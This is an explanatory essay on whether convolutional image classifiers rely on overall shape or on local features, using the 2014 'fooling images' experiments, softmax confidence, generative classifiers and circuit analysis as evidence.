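# Whether convolutional networks recognise overall patterns or add up many small input values, and how to tell

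## The striped school bus and how a network reaches a label

A convolutional network is a program that assigns labels to images. It slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and turns the results into one score per label. By 2014 such networks were approaching human accuracy on some collections of photographs. That year, researchers found that the networks also gave confident labels to images that show no object.

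A network labelled an image of alternating yellow and black bands "school bus", although the image has no wheels, windows or outline of a vehicle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced it with an evolutionary search that kept whichever mutated images scored higher, and they reported confidence of at least 99.6% for it and a set of similar images. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015) pointed out that a school bus looks rather like yellow and black bands if one squints. But the same researchers also obtained confident labels such as "peacock" for images that look like television static, and for those the article suggested that a particular string of coloured pixels might have triggered the label. Deciding whether a network responded to a pattern that people can see or to pixel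 values that nobody would notice requires some idea of how it gets from an image to a label.

### From pixels to features

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a widely used design whose input is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, for a total of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. AlexNet, the network in the school bus experiment, took slightly larger crops of 227 × 227 pixels.

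A filter is a small block of weights. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 of them, one for each colour value of nine neighbouring pixels. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant. In a simplified example, each pixel has one brightness value, 0.8 for yellow and 0 for black, and the filter has weights of +1 along its top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom. Where a yellow band lies above a black one, the sum is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. In the middle of a wide band, the top and bottom rows cancel and the sum is 0. Where black lies above yellow, the sum is −2.4, which most modern networks then replace with 0 using a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The filter therefore detects one kind of stripe edge, and because the same weights apply at every position, it responds equally to that edge anywhere in the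 image.

A layer applies many filters to the same input. The next layer's filters run over these outputs instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges a fixed distance apart. Between some layers, a pooling step replaces each small block of outputs with its maximum or average. This shrinks the grid and discards some information about exactly where a feature occurred.

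Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels to a large set of examples. For most of the networks in this debate, the examples came from ImageNet. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes the standard version as having 1,000 labels and roughly 1.3 million training photographs, which were taken from the web and labelled by people through a crowdsourcing service. The copy of AlexNet that gave the bands a near-certain label had the wrong top answer for 42.6% of real photographs.

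How much of the image can a single unit in the network respond to? The region that can affect it is its receptive field. Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at a time. With a stride of 1, one 3 × 3 layer gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide, two give 5, and three give 7. A layer with a stride of 2 doubles the width that every later layer adds, so the field grows quickly in a deep network. Araujo and colleagues calculate widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 (designed by Simonyan and Zisserman) and 483 for ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015. Late units in these networks can therefore receive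 input from most or all of a 224-pixel image.

A unit's theoretical receptive field is an upper limit on the area that can influence it. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the unit than pixels at its border. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and that the area with noticeable influence is only a fraction of the theoretical field. The architecture allows a network to respond to the layout of a whole bus, but training may not produce a network that does.

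### From features to a confident label

The last layer computes a weighted sum of the final features for each label. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the full set into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

where z with subscript i is the logit of label i, and the sum runs over all labels.

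If a network with 1,000 labels gives "school bus" a logit of 12 and the other 999 labels a logit of 0, its confidence in "school bus" is about 99.4%. This is because e^12 is about 162,755 and e^0 is 1, so the confidence is 162,755 / (162,755 + 999). Lowering every logit by 10, so that "school bus" has 2 and the rest have −10, leaves the confidence at 99.4%, because it depends only on the differences between logits. If "school bus" instead stays at 12 but "minibus" also rises to 12, confidence in "school bus" drops to just under 50%, although the evidence for a school bus has not changed.

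Confidence, then, measures a label's lead over the other labels. An image can increase that lead by raising one logit or lowering the others. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspect that many fooling images (synthetic images that show no recognisable object but get a confident label) work partly by lowering the others. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and large fish, but in their fooling images the scores of such related labels were often unusually low. Nguyen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their weak results on cats and dogs: ImageNet has so many kinds of each that it is hard to find an image that scores high for one breed and low for all similar breeds.

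The standard network also has no label for "none of these". Its 1,000 confidences must add up to 1 even when the image is a set of stripes. It could in principle spread them evenly, at 0.1% each, but ordinary training on photographs does not reward this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a confidence above 50% for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. When they replaced softmax, which makes the confidences add up to 1, with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the rate fell to 68%. The forced choice therefore explains only part of the problem.

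Some of the remainder comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, the network behaves as a linear function, so the gaps between logits generally keep widening. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this almost always leads to high confidence. The theorem does not apply directly to the striped bus, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. But it is a reason not to assume that an unfamiliar input will produce an uncertain answer.

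An obvious remedy is to add the missing label. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network with a 1,001st class of fooling images, and the median confidence reached by a fresh round of evolution fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With a network for handwritten digits, this failed even after 15 rounds. Bendale and Boult instead estimated the probability that an image belonged to an unknown class from how far its pattern of scores lay from that of correctly labelled photographs. This caught many fooling images that a simple confidence threshold missed. More recently, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. But the highest softmax output is still the usual baseline for predicting when a classifier is wrong, according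 to Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), and systems that automatically accept confident answers let confident errors through.

### Sharpening the question

A network's only input is pixel values, and a pattern is a relation among them. A network that responds to a stripe edge does so by adding up weighted pixels, as in the example above. It is therefore more useful to ask which changes to the image change the label than to ask whether the network uses patterns or pixels. Someone could shuffle pieces of the striped image, keep a single edge and blank out the rest, or alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A network that depends on the layout of the bands should react differently to these changes from one that counts edges.

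It helps to watch the logit as well as the label. If the bus logit drops from 20 to 12 while the others stay at 0, the network has lost much of its evidence for a bus, but its confidence falls only from 99.9998% to 99.4%.

The literature contains three views of what the network responds to. The overall-pattern view is that it responds to the arrangement of parts across the whole image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) describe a version of this view as the widely accepted one in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. In that version, layers combine edges into wheels and windows, and then combine those into a car.

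On the local-pattern view, the network detects small patterns anywhere in the image and combines the evidence from them, largely ignoring how they are arranged. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents a network that must work this way, because it scores each small patch separately and averages the scores to get the logits.

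If a network adds up many small input values, contributions from many pixels can together determine the label, even though each is too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that when a network has many inputs, tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

These views can all be true of the same network, which might take most of its evidence from local patterns, gain a little from their arrangement, and still change its label after thousands of input changes too small to see. Different views can also be true of different networks, so an answer for AlexNet in 2014 may not hold for a current network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that the kinds of feature a network relies on vary with its architecture, training method and field. Models for everyday photographs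 relied most on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

### What a network represents, what it uses and what triggers a label

Much of the apparent conflict between experiments comes from running together three different properties of a network.

A network represents a feature of an image if an observer can read that feature off the network's internal values. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, test for this by freezing a network and training a simple decoder on the values in one layer. Even an untrained network can pass this test, because its values can retain information that it has not learned to use. They gave an AlexNet with random weights pictures of a large letter made up of copies of a smaller one. Their decoders identified the large letter and the small letter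 with more than 60% accuracy each, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

A network uses a feature on ordinary photographs if changing that feature changes its scores, but it can represent more information than it uses. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) extracted more shape information from the later layers of a trained network than its labels reflected. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, AlexNet's label matched the shape 16.4% of the time and the texture 41.8%.

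Failing to decode a feature doesn't prove that the network ignores it, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined counting in vision transformers, a newer type of network that keeps a separate set of values for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, decoders recovered little of the count from the patches that showed objects, yet overwriting those patches' values flipped the answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from these patches, but overwriting their values no longer affected the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore recommend that researchers remove or change the information in question and check whether later computations change as expected.

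Finally, a pattern triggers a label if it is enough to produce that label on an artificial image, even one unlike anything in the network's training data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues (2020) reduced small photographs to sparse subsets of their pixels, and networks still classified them with at least 99% confidence. Those pixels were sufficient for the label but may not have been necessary, because the rest of the photograph might have been sufficient too.

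The striped image shows that yellow and black bands were enough to trigger the school bus label in that network. Nguyen and colleagues note that the evolutionary search only had to find features that distinguish school buses from the other 999 labels, so it could leave out everything else typical of a bus. In a real photograph, the windows, wheels or road might be enough to produce the label without the stripes. Testing this requires altering photographs of buses, for instance by repainting a bus grey while keeping its outline intact, and measuring how far the school bus logit falls.

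## How the striped image was made and why it has visible structure

Nguyen and colleagues made the striped image by searching for any image that the network would label confidently, without starting from a photograph. The images they found depended on both the network and the program that drew the candidates. Altering photographs of buses, by contrast, would show what the network uses on real images.

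### The search

The researchers used a pre-trained copy of AlexNet from the software package Caffe and changed only the images, not the network's weights. Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place for each of the 1,000 labels, and each place holds the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that label. At each step, the program picks a random image from the archive, mutates it and runs the result through the network, which returns a confidence for each label. The new image replaces the stored image for any label where it receives a higher confidence. A mutated "starfish" image can therefore become the best "school bus" so far and be mutated again in later steps.

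For ImageNet labels, the program averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image: the centre, the four corners and the mirror images of all five. This favoured patterns that keep the confidence high after a shift of up to 29 pixels or a left-right flip, as horizontal bands do. Nothing in the procedure favoured images that look like a bus to a person, although the researchers had hoped recognisable images would emerge.

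### Direct encoding and CPPN encoding

Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stores a hue, a saturation and a brightness for each of 256 × 256 pixels, which makes 196,608 numbers. These start as random noise and mutate separately. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in any mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. A mutation at generation 10,000 therefore alters about 19 numbers on average. After generation 15,000 it alters fewer than one, so the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run could change the image very little.

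The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The program runs it once for every pixel to draw the image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) says that CPPNs are designed to encode regularities and symmetries, and that each one draws only a single image. The nodes in a CPPN apply simple functions. Passing the horizontal position x through a bell curve makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical position y through a sine makes it repeat from top to bottom.

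A sine of y is nearly all that a striped bus needs. The following formula is an illustration, not the one that evolved:

$$H = 50^\circ, \qquad S = 1, \qquad V(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10 \sin(2\pi k y / 256)}}$$

H is the hue, here yellow, S is the saturation and V is the brightness. With k = 4, the sine is 1 at y = 16, so V is almost 1 and the pixel is bright yellow. At y = 48 the sine is −1 and V is almost 0, which makes the pixel black whatever its hue. The pattern repeats every 64 pixels, giving four yellow bands and four black ones, each 32 pixels high. The bands are horizontal because x does not appear in the formula. A single mutation that changes k from 4 to 8 makes every band half as high. The direct encoding would have to set tens of thousands of independent numbers correctly to draw the same picture.

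CPPNs in this experiment began with no hidden nodes and gained them over time, so the search tried simple images first. But the encoding can also draw recognisable objects. On the website Picbreeder, people choose which CPPN images will breed, and one lineage ended in a butterfly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) displays the hidden nodes of the butterfly's CPPN one by one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet a selection of Picbreeder images, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The encoding could therefore produce recognisable images that AlexNet labels sensibly, but the search could get high scores from the network without them.

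### How confident the network became

With the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 labels had an image at 99% or more. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. That is about as high as for real photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, for which *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a median of 86.7%. The median over all 50,000 validation photographs was 60.3%. On handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations.

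AlexNet does not need visible structure to give a confident answer, though the gap on ImageNet might suggest that it does. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment in *SPOOF* and at first reproduced the gap on AlexNet, with median confidence of 90.81% for CPPNs and 25.89% for direct encoding. The original settings had allowed about 2,000 trial images per label for CPPNs and 8,000 for direct encoding. With 50,000 for each, direct encoding caught up.

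They also tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and added a simpler method of their own. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the target label rises. The table shows the median confidence each method reached.

| Network | CPPN, original settings | CPPN, longer search | Direct, original settings | Direct, longer search | Single-pixel changes |
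|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The single-pixel method changed only 1.25% of the pixels on ResNet-50 and 3.62% on the transformer, so its images are nearly blank. High confidence therefore requires neither regular patterns nor static across the whole image. The CPPN encoding was faster on AlexNet, getting most of the way to high confidence with a quarter of the trial images.

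### Why the bands are visible

The stripes look like a design because a CPPN with few nodes can produce little except bands, gradients, grids and symmetrical shapes. It produces these for every label, including labels for things that have none of them. If the same search had used the direct encoding, the best "school bus" would have looked like static.

The image is yellow and black because the search selected images by the network's scores. The CPPN images for different labels differ widely, and many contain something typical of the object, such as orange on blue for a starfish, red stitching on white for a baseball, or a grid of buttons for a remote control. On handwritten digits, images for "1" tended to have vertical bars and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half, and similar features appeared across 50 further runs. In one run, three kinds of lizard ended up with much the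 same image, and in another run the same three ended up with a different one. Evidently, several patterns can trigger each label, and the search keeps whichever it finds and can improve.

Tests suggest that colour also matters to the school bus label in photographs. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the effect of swapping colour channels in ImageNet photographs. Averaged over two swaps, only 8.33% of the 42 school bus images kept their correct label. One swap exchanged red and green, which turns an orange-yellow bus yellow-green, and only three of the 42 images kept the label. That swap also recoloured the road and sky, so some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the whole scene. Still, the bus's outline, wheels and windows remained in place, and they were seldom enough for the network to label the image correctly.

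### Transfer to other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the evolved images depended on accidents in one network's weights. They trained two copies of the same ImageNet architecture from different random starting weights, evolved CPPN images on each, and tested each set of images on the other network. On average, 64.4% of the images received the same top label from both networks, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. But only 6.1% received that label with at least 99% confidence from both, and 96.6% of the matching images scored higher on the network they had evolved for. The images seem to combine a pattern that both networks had learned with fine details tuned to one network.

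Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images that evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet gave the same top label to 17.3% of the images that evolved on AlexNet. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, after 4,000 generations it had still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 labels.

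On the developer site of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the researchers add that a colleague pointed a phone's image-recognition app at a laptop showing the fooling images, and the app mislabelled them too. The camera changed the scale, angle and lighting, which changed practically every pixel value. This is only an anecdote, but together with the transfer results it makes it unlikely that the CPPN images that transferred worked because of their exact pixel values. The static-like images could still have worked that way, because the transfer tests used only CPPN images.

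The encoding also affected the retraining experiment, where adding a label for fooling images helped on ImageNet but not on handwritten digits. The researchers gave the new label 9,000 training images, about seven times as many as an ordinary label, and report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder under the new label, so it had learned to detect the style of CPPNs in general. Retraining may have failed on digits because, as the researchers suggest, CPPN images are harder to tell from simple pen strokes than from photographs.

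Gupta and colleagues got much weaker protection when they retrained only the last layer of each network. The CPPN median fell from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet and rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. Direct encoding dropped from 79.51% to 2.60% on ResNet-50, but the single-pixel method still reached 99.72% there when allowed three times as many trials. These results do not contradict the 2014 experiment, in which the whole network was trained from scratch and its features could therefore change.

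### Following the gradient

Evolution uses only the network's outputs. A researcher who has the weights can do better by calculating, for every pixel value at once, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's confidence. Gradient ascent repeats this calculation, each time changing the whole image slightly in the direction that increases confidence fastest. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable.

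They then added regularisation, a pressure towards some kinds of image that has nothing to do with the label. The simplest version shrinks the image slightly at every step:

$$X \leftarrow (1 - \gamma)\,X + \eta\, \nabla_X\, p_c(X)$$

X is the image after subtracting the average image, p_c is the confidence in the target label, η is the step size and γ is the amount of shrinkage. The shrinkage makes a pixel value fade unless the gradient keeps renewing it. With γ = 0.01, the average confidence was 98.59%. Another version also blurred the image a little after each step and set the weakest 20% of pixels to zero. With stronger blurring and smaller steps, confidence never reached 99% for many labels, but some of the images became clearer. The network was unchanged, but blurring suppressed fine grain, so the search had to raise confidence through broader shapes.

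*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) gets more natural images out of discriminative models by storing the image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and optimising them all together. Adjusting a coarse layer changes a large area at once, much as adjusting a CPPN does. As in photographs, the power in the resulting images falls with the square of spatial frequency, so broad variations dominate fine ones.

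In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen and other colleagues went further by using a trained image generator as a prior, a built-in preference for certain images. The search adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The images that most strongly activated the output units of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, now looked like the labelled objects.

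Similar classifiers yielded static, stripes or realistic objects depending on what produced the candidate images, so the pictures do not directly show what a classifier has stored. A realistic volcano from a trained generator shows that the classifier accepts such an image, but the generator may have supplied the coherent outline, the plausible lighting and the sky. Likewise, the straight, evenly spaced bands in the striped bus image do not establish whether the network is sensitive to spacing.

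### Two explanations from the original experiment

CPPNs readily produce repeated patterns, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the repetition in their images raised the networks' confidence by removing some of the repeated elements by hand. In many images confidence fell, though only slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. If a network had properly learned global structure, they argue, images with many pairs of fox ears or many rows of remote-control buttons should score lower, because real objects do not look like that.

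The removal test is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. Removing copies changes both the number of parts and the overall layout, so either could cause a drop. The logit may also drop much more than the confidence does. And a network could use the arrangement of parts in photographs and still apply the label to a wall of buttons when no other label fits better.

Their leading hypothesis is that AlexNet gives such images high confidence because it is a discriminative model, trained only to tell labels apart. Such a model divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label, and a region can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. Suppose a network with two labels measured only s, the amount of yellow-and-black contrast, and gave "school bus" a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s). Bus photographs with an s of about 4 would receive about 98.2%. An artificial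 image with an s of 8 would receive 99.97%, even if no training photograph came near that value, because nothing in training would lower the confidence there. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise attribute large regions of high confidence to the nearly linear behaviour of such networks.

The two explanations are compatible. If training rewards only separating the labels, a network can succeed using local features without learning the rest of the bus. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is the features, the network needs to learn the layout of objects. If the problem is the size of the regions, it needs some measure of how ordinary an image is.

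### Would a generative model notice?

A generative model offers such a measure. It learns p(x | y), how probable an image x is among images with the label y, and obtains the label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\, p(y')$$

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that fooling images might have a low p(x), the probability of the image under a generative model, and that a system could then lower its confidence in the label. They did not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet.

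Bayes' rule can give a high probability to a label that fits an image poorly. Suppose two labels are equally common, and an image has a probability density of 10⁻⁹ under "school bus" and 10⁻¹² under "minibus". The rule gives "school bus" a probability of 99.9%, even if real buses have densities a billion times higher. Only the densities before the division show that the image fits neither label. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) presents this extra information as an advantage of generative classifiers, since their likelihoods, unlike softmax confidences, need not add up to 1.

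But p(x) was a poor guide to what is unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. All of them gave photographs of house numbers a higher p(x) than the kind of picture they were trained on. A model trained on ImageNet did the same.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found a pattern behind such errors, in which simple images receive the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. They measured how well likelihood separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. Random noise scored 1.000, while images of a single flat colour scored 0.024, which means the model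 almost always gave them higher likelihoods than real photographs.

By this evidence, a low p(x) would probably expose the static-like fooling images and miss the striped bus. Plain bands are close to flat colour in complexity, although Serrà and colleagues did not test evolved images. Their proposed correction subtracts the length of the compressed image from the model's own measure of surprise:

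$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per colour value. A flat image compresses to almost nothing, so even a little surprise now stands out, and the score for flat colour rose from 0.024 to 1.000. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed another fix in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their method checks whether the likelihoods are typical of the training data, so it can also reject inputs that are too probable. Either method might detect the bands where p(x) alone would not.

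### Generative classifiers at full scale

Text-to-image models eventually made generative classification of ordinary photographs possible. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three of these models into classifiers. To classify an image with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise, they added noise to the image and had the model reconstruct it once for each label, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the label. They then chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original.

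Researchers tested models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured shape bias, which is the share of answers matching the shape among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion scored 99% and 93%, and Parti, which generates images piece by piece, scored 92%. People averaged 96%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 21%. The high scores could mean that generative models attend to whole objects, but these models also differed from ResNet-50 in size, training data and input resolution. The researchers also suspected that diffusion noise had taught Imagen and Stable Diffusion to ignore fine texture. When they added similar noise to a ResNet-50's training and testing images, its score rose to 78%.

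Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, traced Imagen's shape bias to the size of its test images, which were 64 × 64 pixels. Shrinking an image removes fine texture but leaves the outline. When they blurred the input to a discriminative version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96% without retraining. Its accuracy across a set of distorted images fell from 78% to 72%. Imagen's score is therefore weak evidence that generative training produces a preference for shape.

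Generative training does seem to increase shape bias when nothing else varies. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture on the same data with different mixtures of generative and discriminative objectives. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, to almost 70% in the best mixtures. They attribute this to the fact that a generative model must give coherent whole images a high probability, whereas a discriminative model can succeed by using local texture that predicts the label. On all six of their comparisons with people, though, a mixture came closer to human behaviour than either objective alone.

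The most direct support for the 2014 hypothesis comes from work on shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a discriminative network largely stops learning from an example once it can classify it confidently using a shortcut, while a generative model must still account for the rest of the image. Their generative classifiers did best on all five benchmarks tested. On tissue slides from a hospital not included in training, accuracy was 90.8%, against 78.3% for standard training. The margin was sometimes slim. In a test of hair colour where gender acts as the shortcut, accuracy on the worst-affected group was 69.4%, against 68.9% for a discriminative method that rebalances the data.

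*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also lists resistance to adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to alter the label, among the reported strengths of generative classifiers. None of these experiments evolved images against a generative classifier, which is needed to test the original hypothesis. The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. The 2014 search with CPPNs needed about two million trial images. A diffusion classifier like the one Jaini and colleagues used makes at least one reconstruction per label for each image, so repeating the search with 1,000 labels would take at least two billion reconstructions.

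## The case that networks recognise overall patterns

In the mid-2010s, the common account of convolutional networks was that they recognise an object from its parts and how they fit together. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) set out this account in a review article in *Nature*. The first layer typically detects edges at particular orientations and places. The second detects motifs, which are small arrangements of edges. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. A network that works this way would label a photograph "school bus" because the photograph shows a row of windows above wheels on a long yellow body.

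### Why a network might learn this

The architecture of a convolutional network allows it to recognise overall patterns, because receptive fields grow with depth and a late unit can receive input from a car's wheel and roof at once. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes deeper layers as having access to relations between distant regions, although its silhouette and scrambling tests count against the overall-pattern view.

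Pooling helps the detectors tolerate small shifts in position. The rim and hub of a wheel rarely have exactly the same relative positions in two photographs, and a pooling step can give the same output when a feature moves slightly. Pooling discards some of the layout, but if a network halves the width of its grid five times, a 224-pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid, which is still fine enough to register that windows lie above wheels.

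LeCun and colleagues also explain why training might favour such a hierarchy. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, can have very different pixels if the pose and background change, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can look almost identical. A classifier that only weighed raw pixels could not group the two Samoyeds and exclude the wolf. LeCun and colleagues argue that a layered network can, because natural images consist of objects that divide into parts, motifs and edges. The example shows that a network needs better features than single pixels, but the texture of the fur might separate dog from wolf as well as shape would.

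### Tests with shape alone

If networks recognise objects by shape, they should still recognise them when an image shows only shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three networks on drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as silhouettes. Although trained only on photographs, the networks correctly identified about 80–90% of the colour drawings. Accuracy fell by about 15% for greyscale drawings and by about another 30% for silhouettes, but stayed well above chance.

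Thirty people, ten for each version, saw the same drawings for a tenth of a second each. They also did considerably worse on silhouettes, though still better than the networks. GoogLeNet failed more often on the silhouettes that people found hard. Some of the networks' errors, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, suggest a reliance on shape, but others, such as "whistle" for a lion, have no obvious explanation.

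Kubilius and colleagues also tested whether networks group shapes as people do. They used nine invented shapes that varied in two ways: the outline was tall, square or wide, and the contour was spiky, smooth or cube-like. People grouped the shapes by contour. The top layers of most of the networks did too, while simpler single-layer models mostly grouped them by how much their pixels overlapped. The researchers took this as evidence of human-like sensitivity to shape. But a spike is a local feature. The proportions of the outline are a property of the whole object, and they influenced the networks less. The result therefore fits the local-pattern view at least as well.

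In another experiment they used 22 sets of three simple solids. Each set had an original, a variant that differed from it in degree, and a variant that differed in kind, for instance with converging edges in place of parallel ones. People find a change in kind more noticeable than a change in degree, even when it alters no more pixels. The networks' internal values also usually changed more when the solid changed in kind, and in some layers this was true for all 22 sets. The exceptions tended to involve the change from a straight to a curved axis, a property of the whole solid to which people are very sensitive.

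*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. A child who learns the name of a new object tends to extend it to things of the same shape. The researchers used the last-layer features of an Inception network, from the same family as GoogLeNet, to compare a new object with two others, one of the same shape but a different colour and one of the same colour but a different shape. They gave the new object the name of the one whose features were closer to its own.

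The Inception network matched images by shape 68% of the time on 50 sets of photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on 30 sets from the web. A system designed to learn labels from single examples, which took its input from Inception, did so 70% and 100% of the time, respectively. The rate varied between copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 15 copies with nearly identical accuracy, it averaged 62.8% on the laboratory photographs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points.

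This test compared shape with colour, not texture, and a match in shape need not be a match in overall shape. One set compared a silver tuning fork with a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The network's features for the two forks could have been similar because the forks have the same outline, or because they have the same prongs and small contours. Ritter and colleagues say that their test does not reveal the mechanism.

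### A car detector in the weights

More direct evidence comes from the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and the circuits that connect them. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses much the same definition, but extends it to larger components such as whole layers.

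One unit in a middle-to-late layer detects cars. Its inputs include earlier features that detect windows and wheels. Each feature connects to the car unit through a small grid of weights, with one weight for each position in the unit's input area. For windows, the positive weights are at the top of the grid, and for wheels they are at the bottom.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why this makes the unit sensitive to arrangement:

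$$a = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{p} u_p\, g_p + \sum_{p} v_p\, h_p - 1.5\right)$$

Here a is the unit's output, g is how strongly the earlier layer detects a window at position p, and h is the same for a wheel. Let the window weights u be +1 in the top half of the grid and −1 in the bottom half, and let the wheel weights v be the reverse. A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the unit responds. A wheel above a window gives −1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5, which the network replaces with 0. A window on its own also gives 0. If every weight were +1, both arrangements would give 0.5, so the unit would respond to a window and a wheel in any order.

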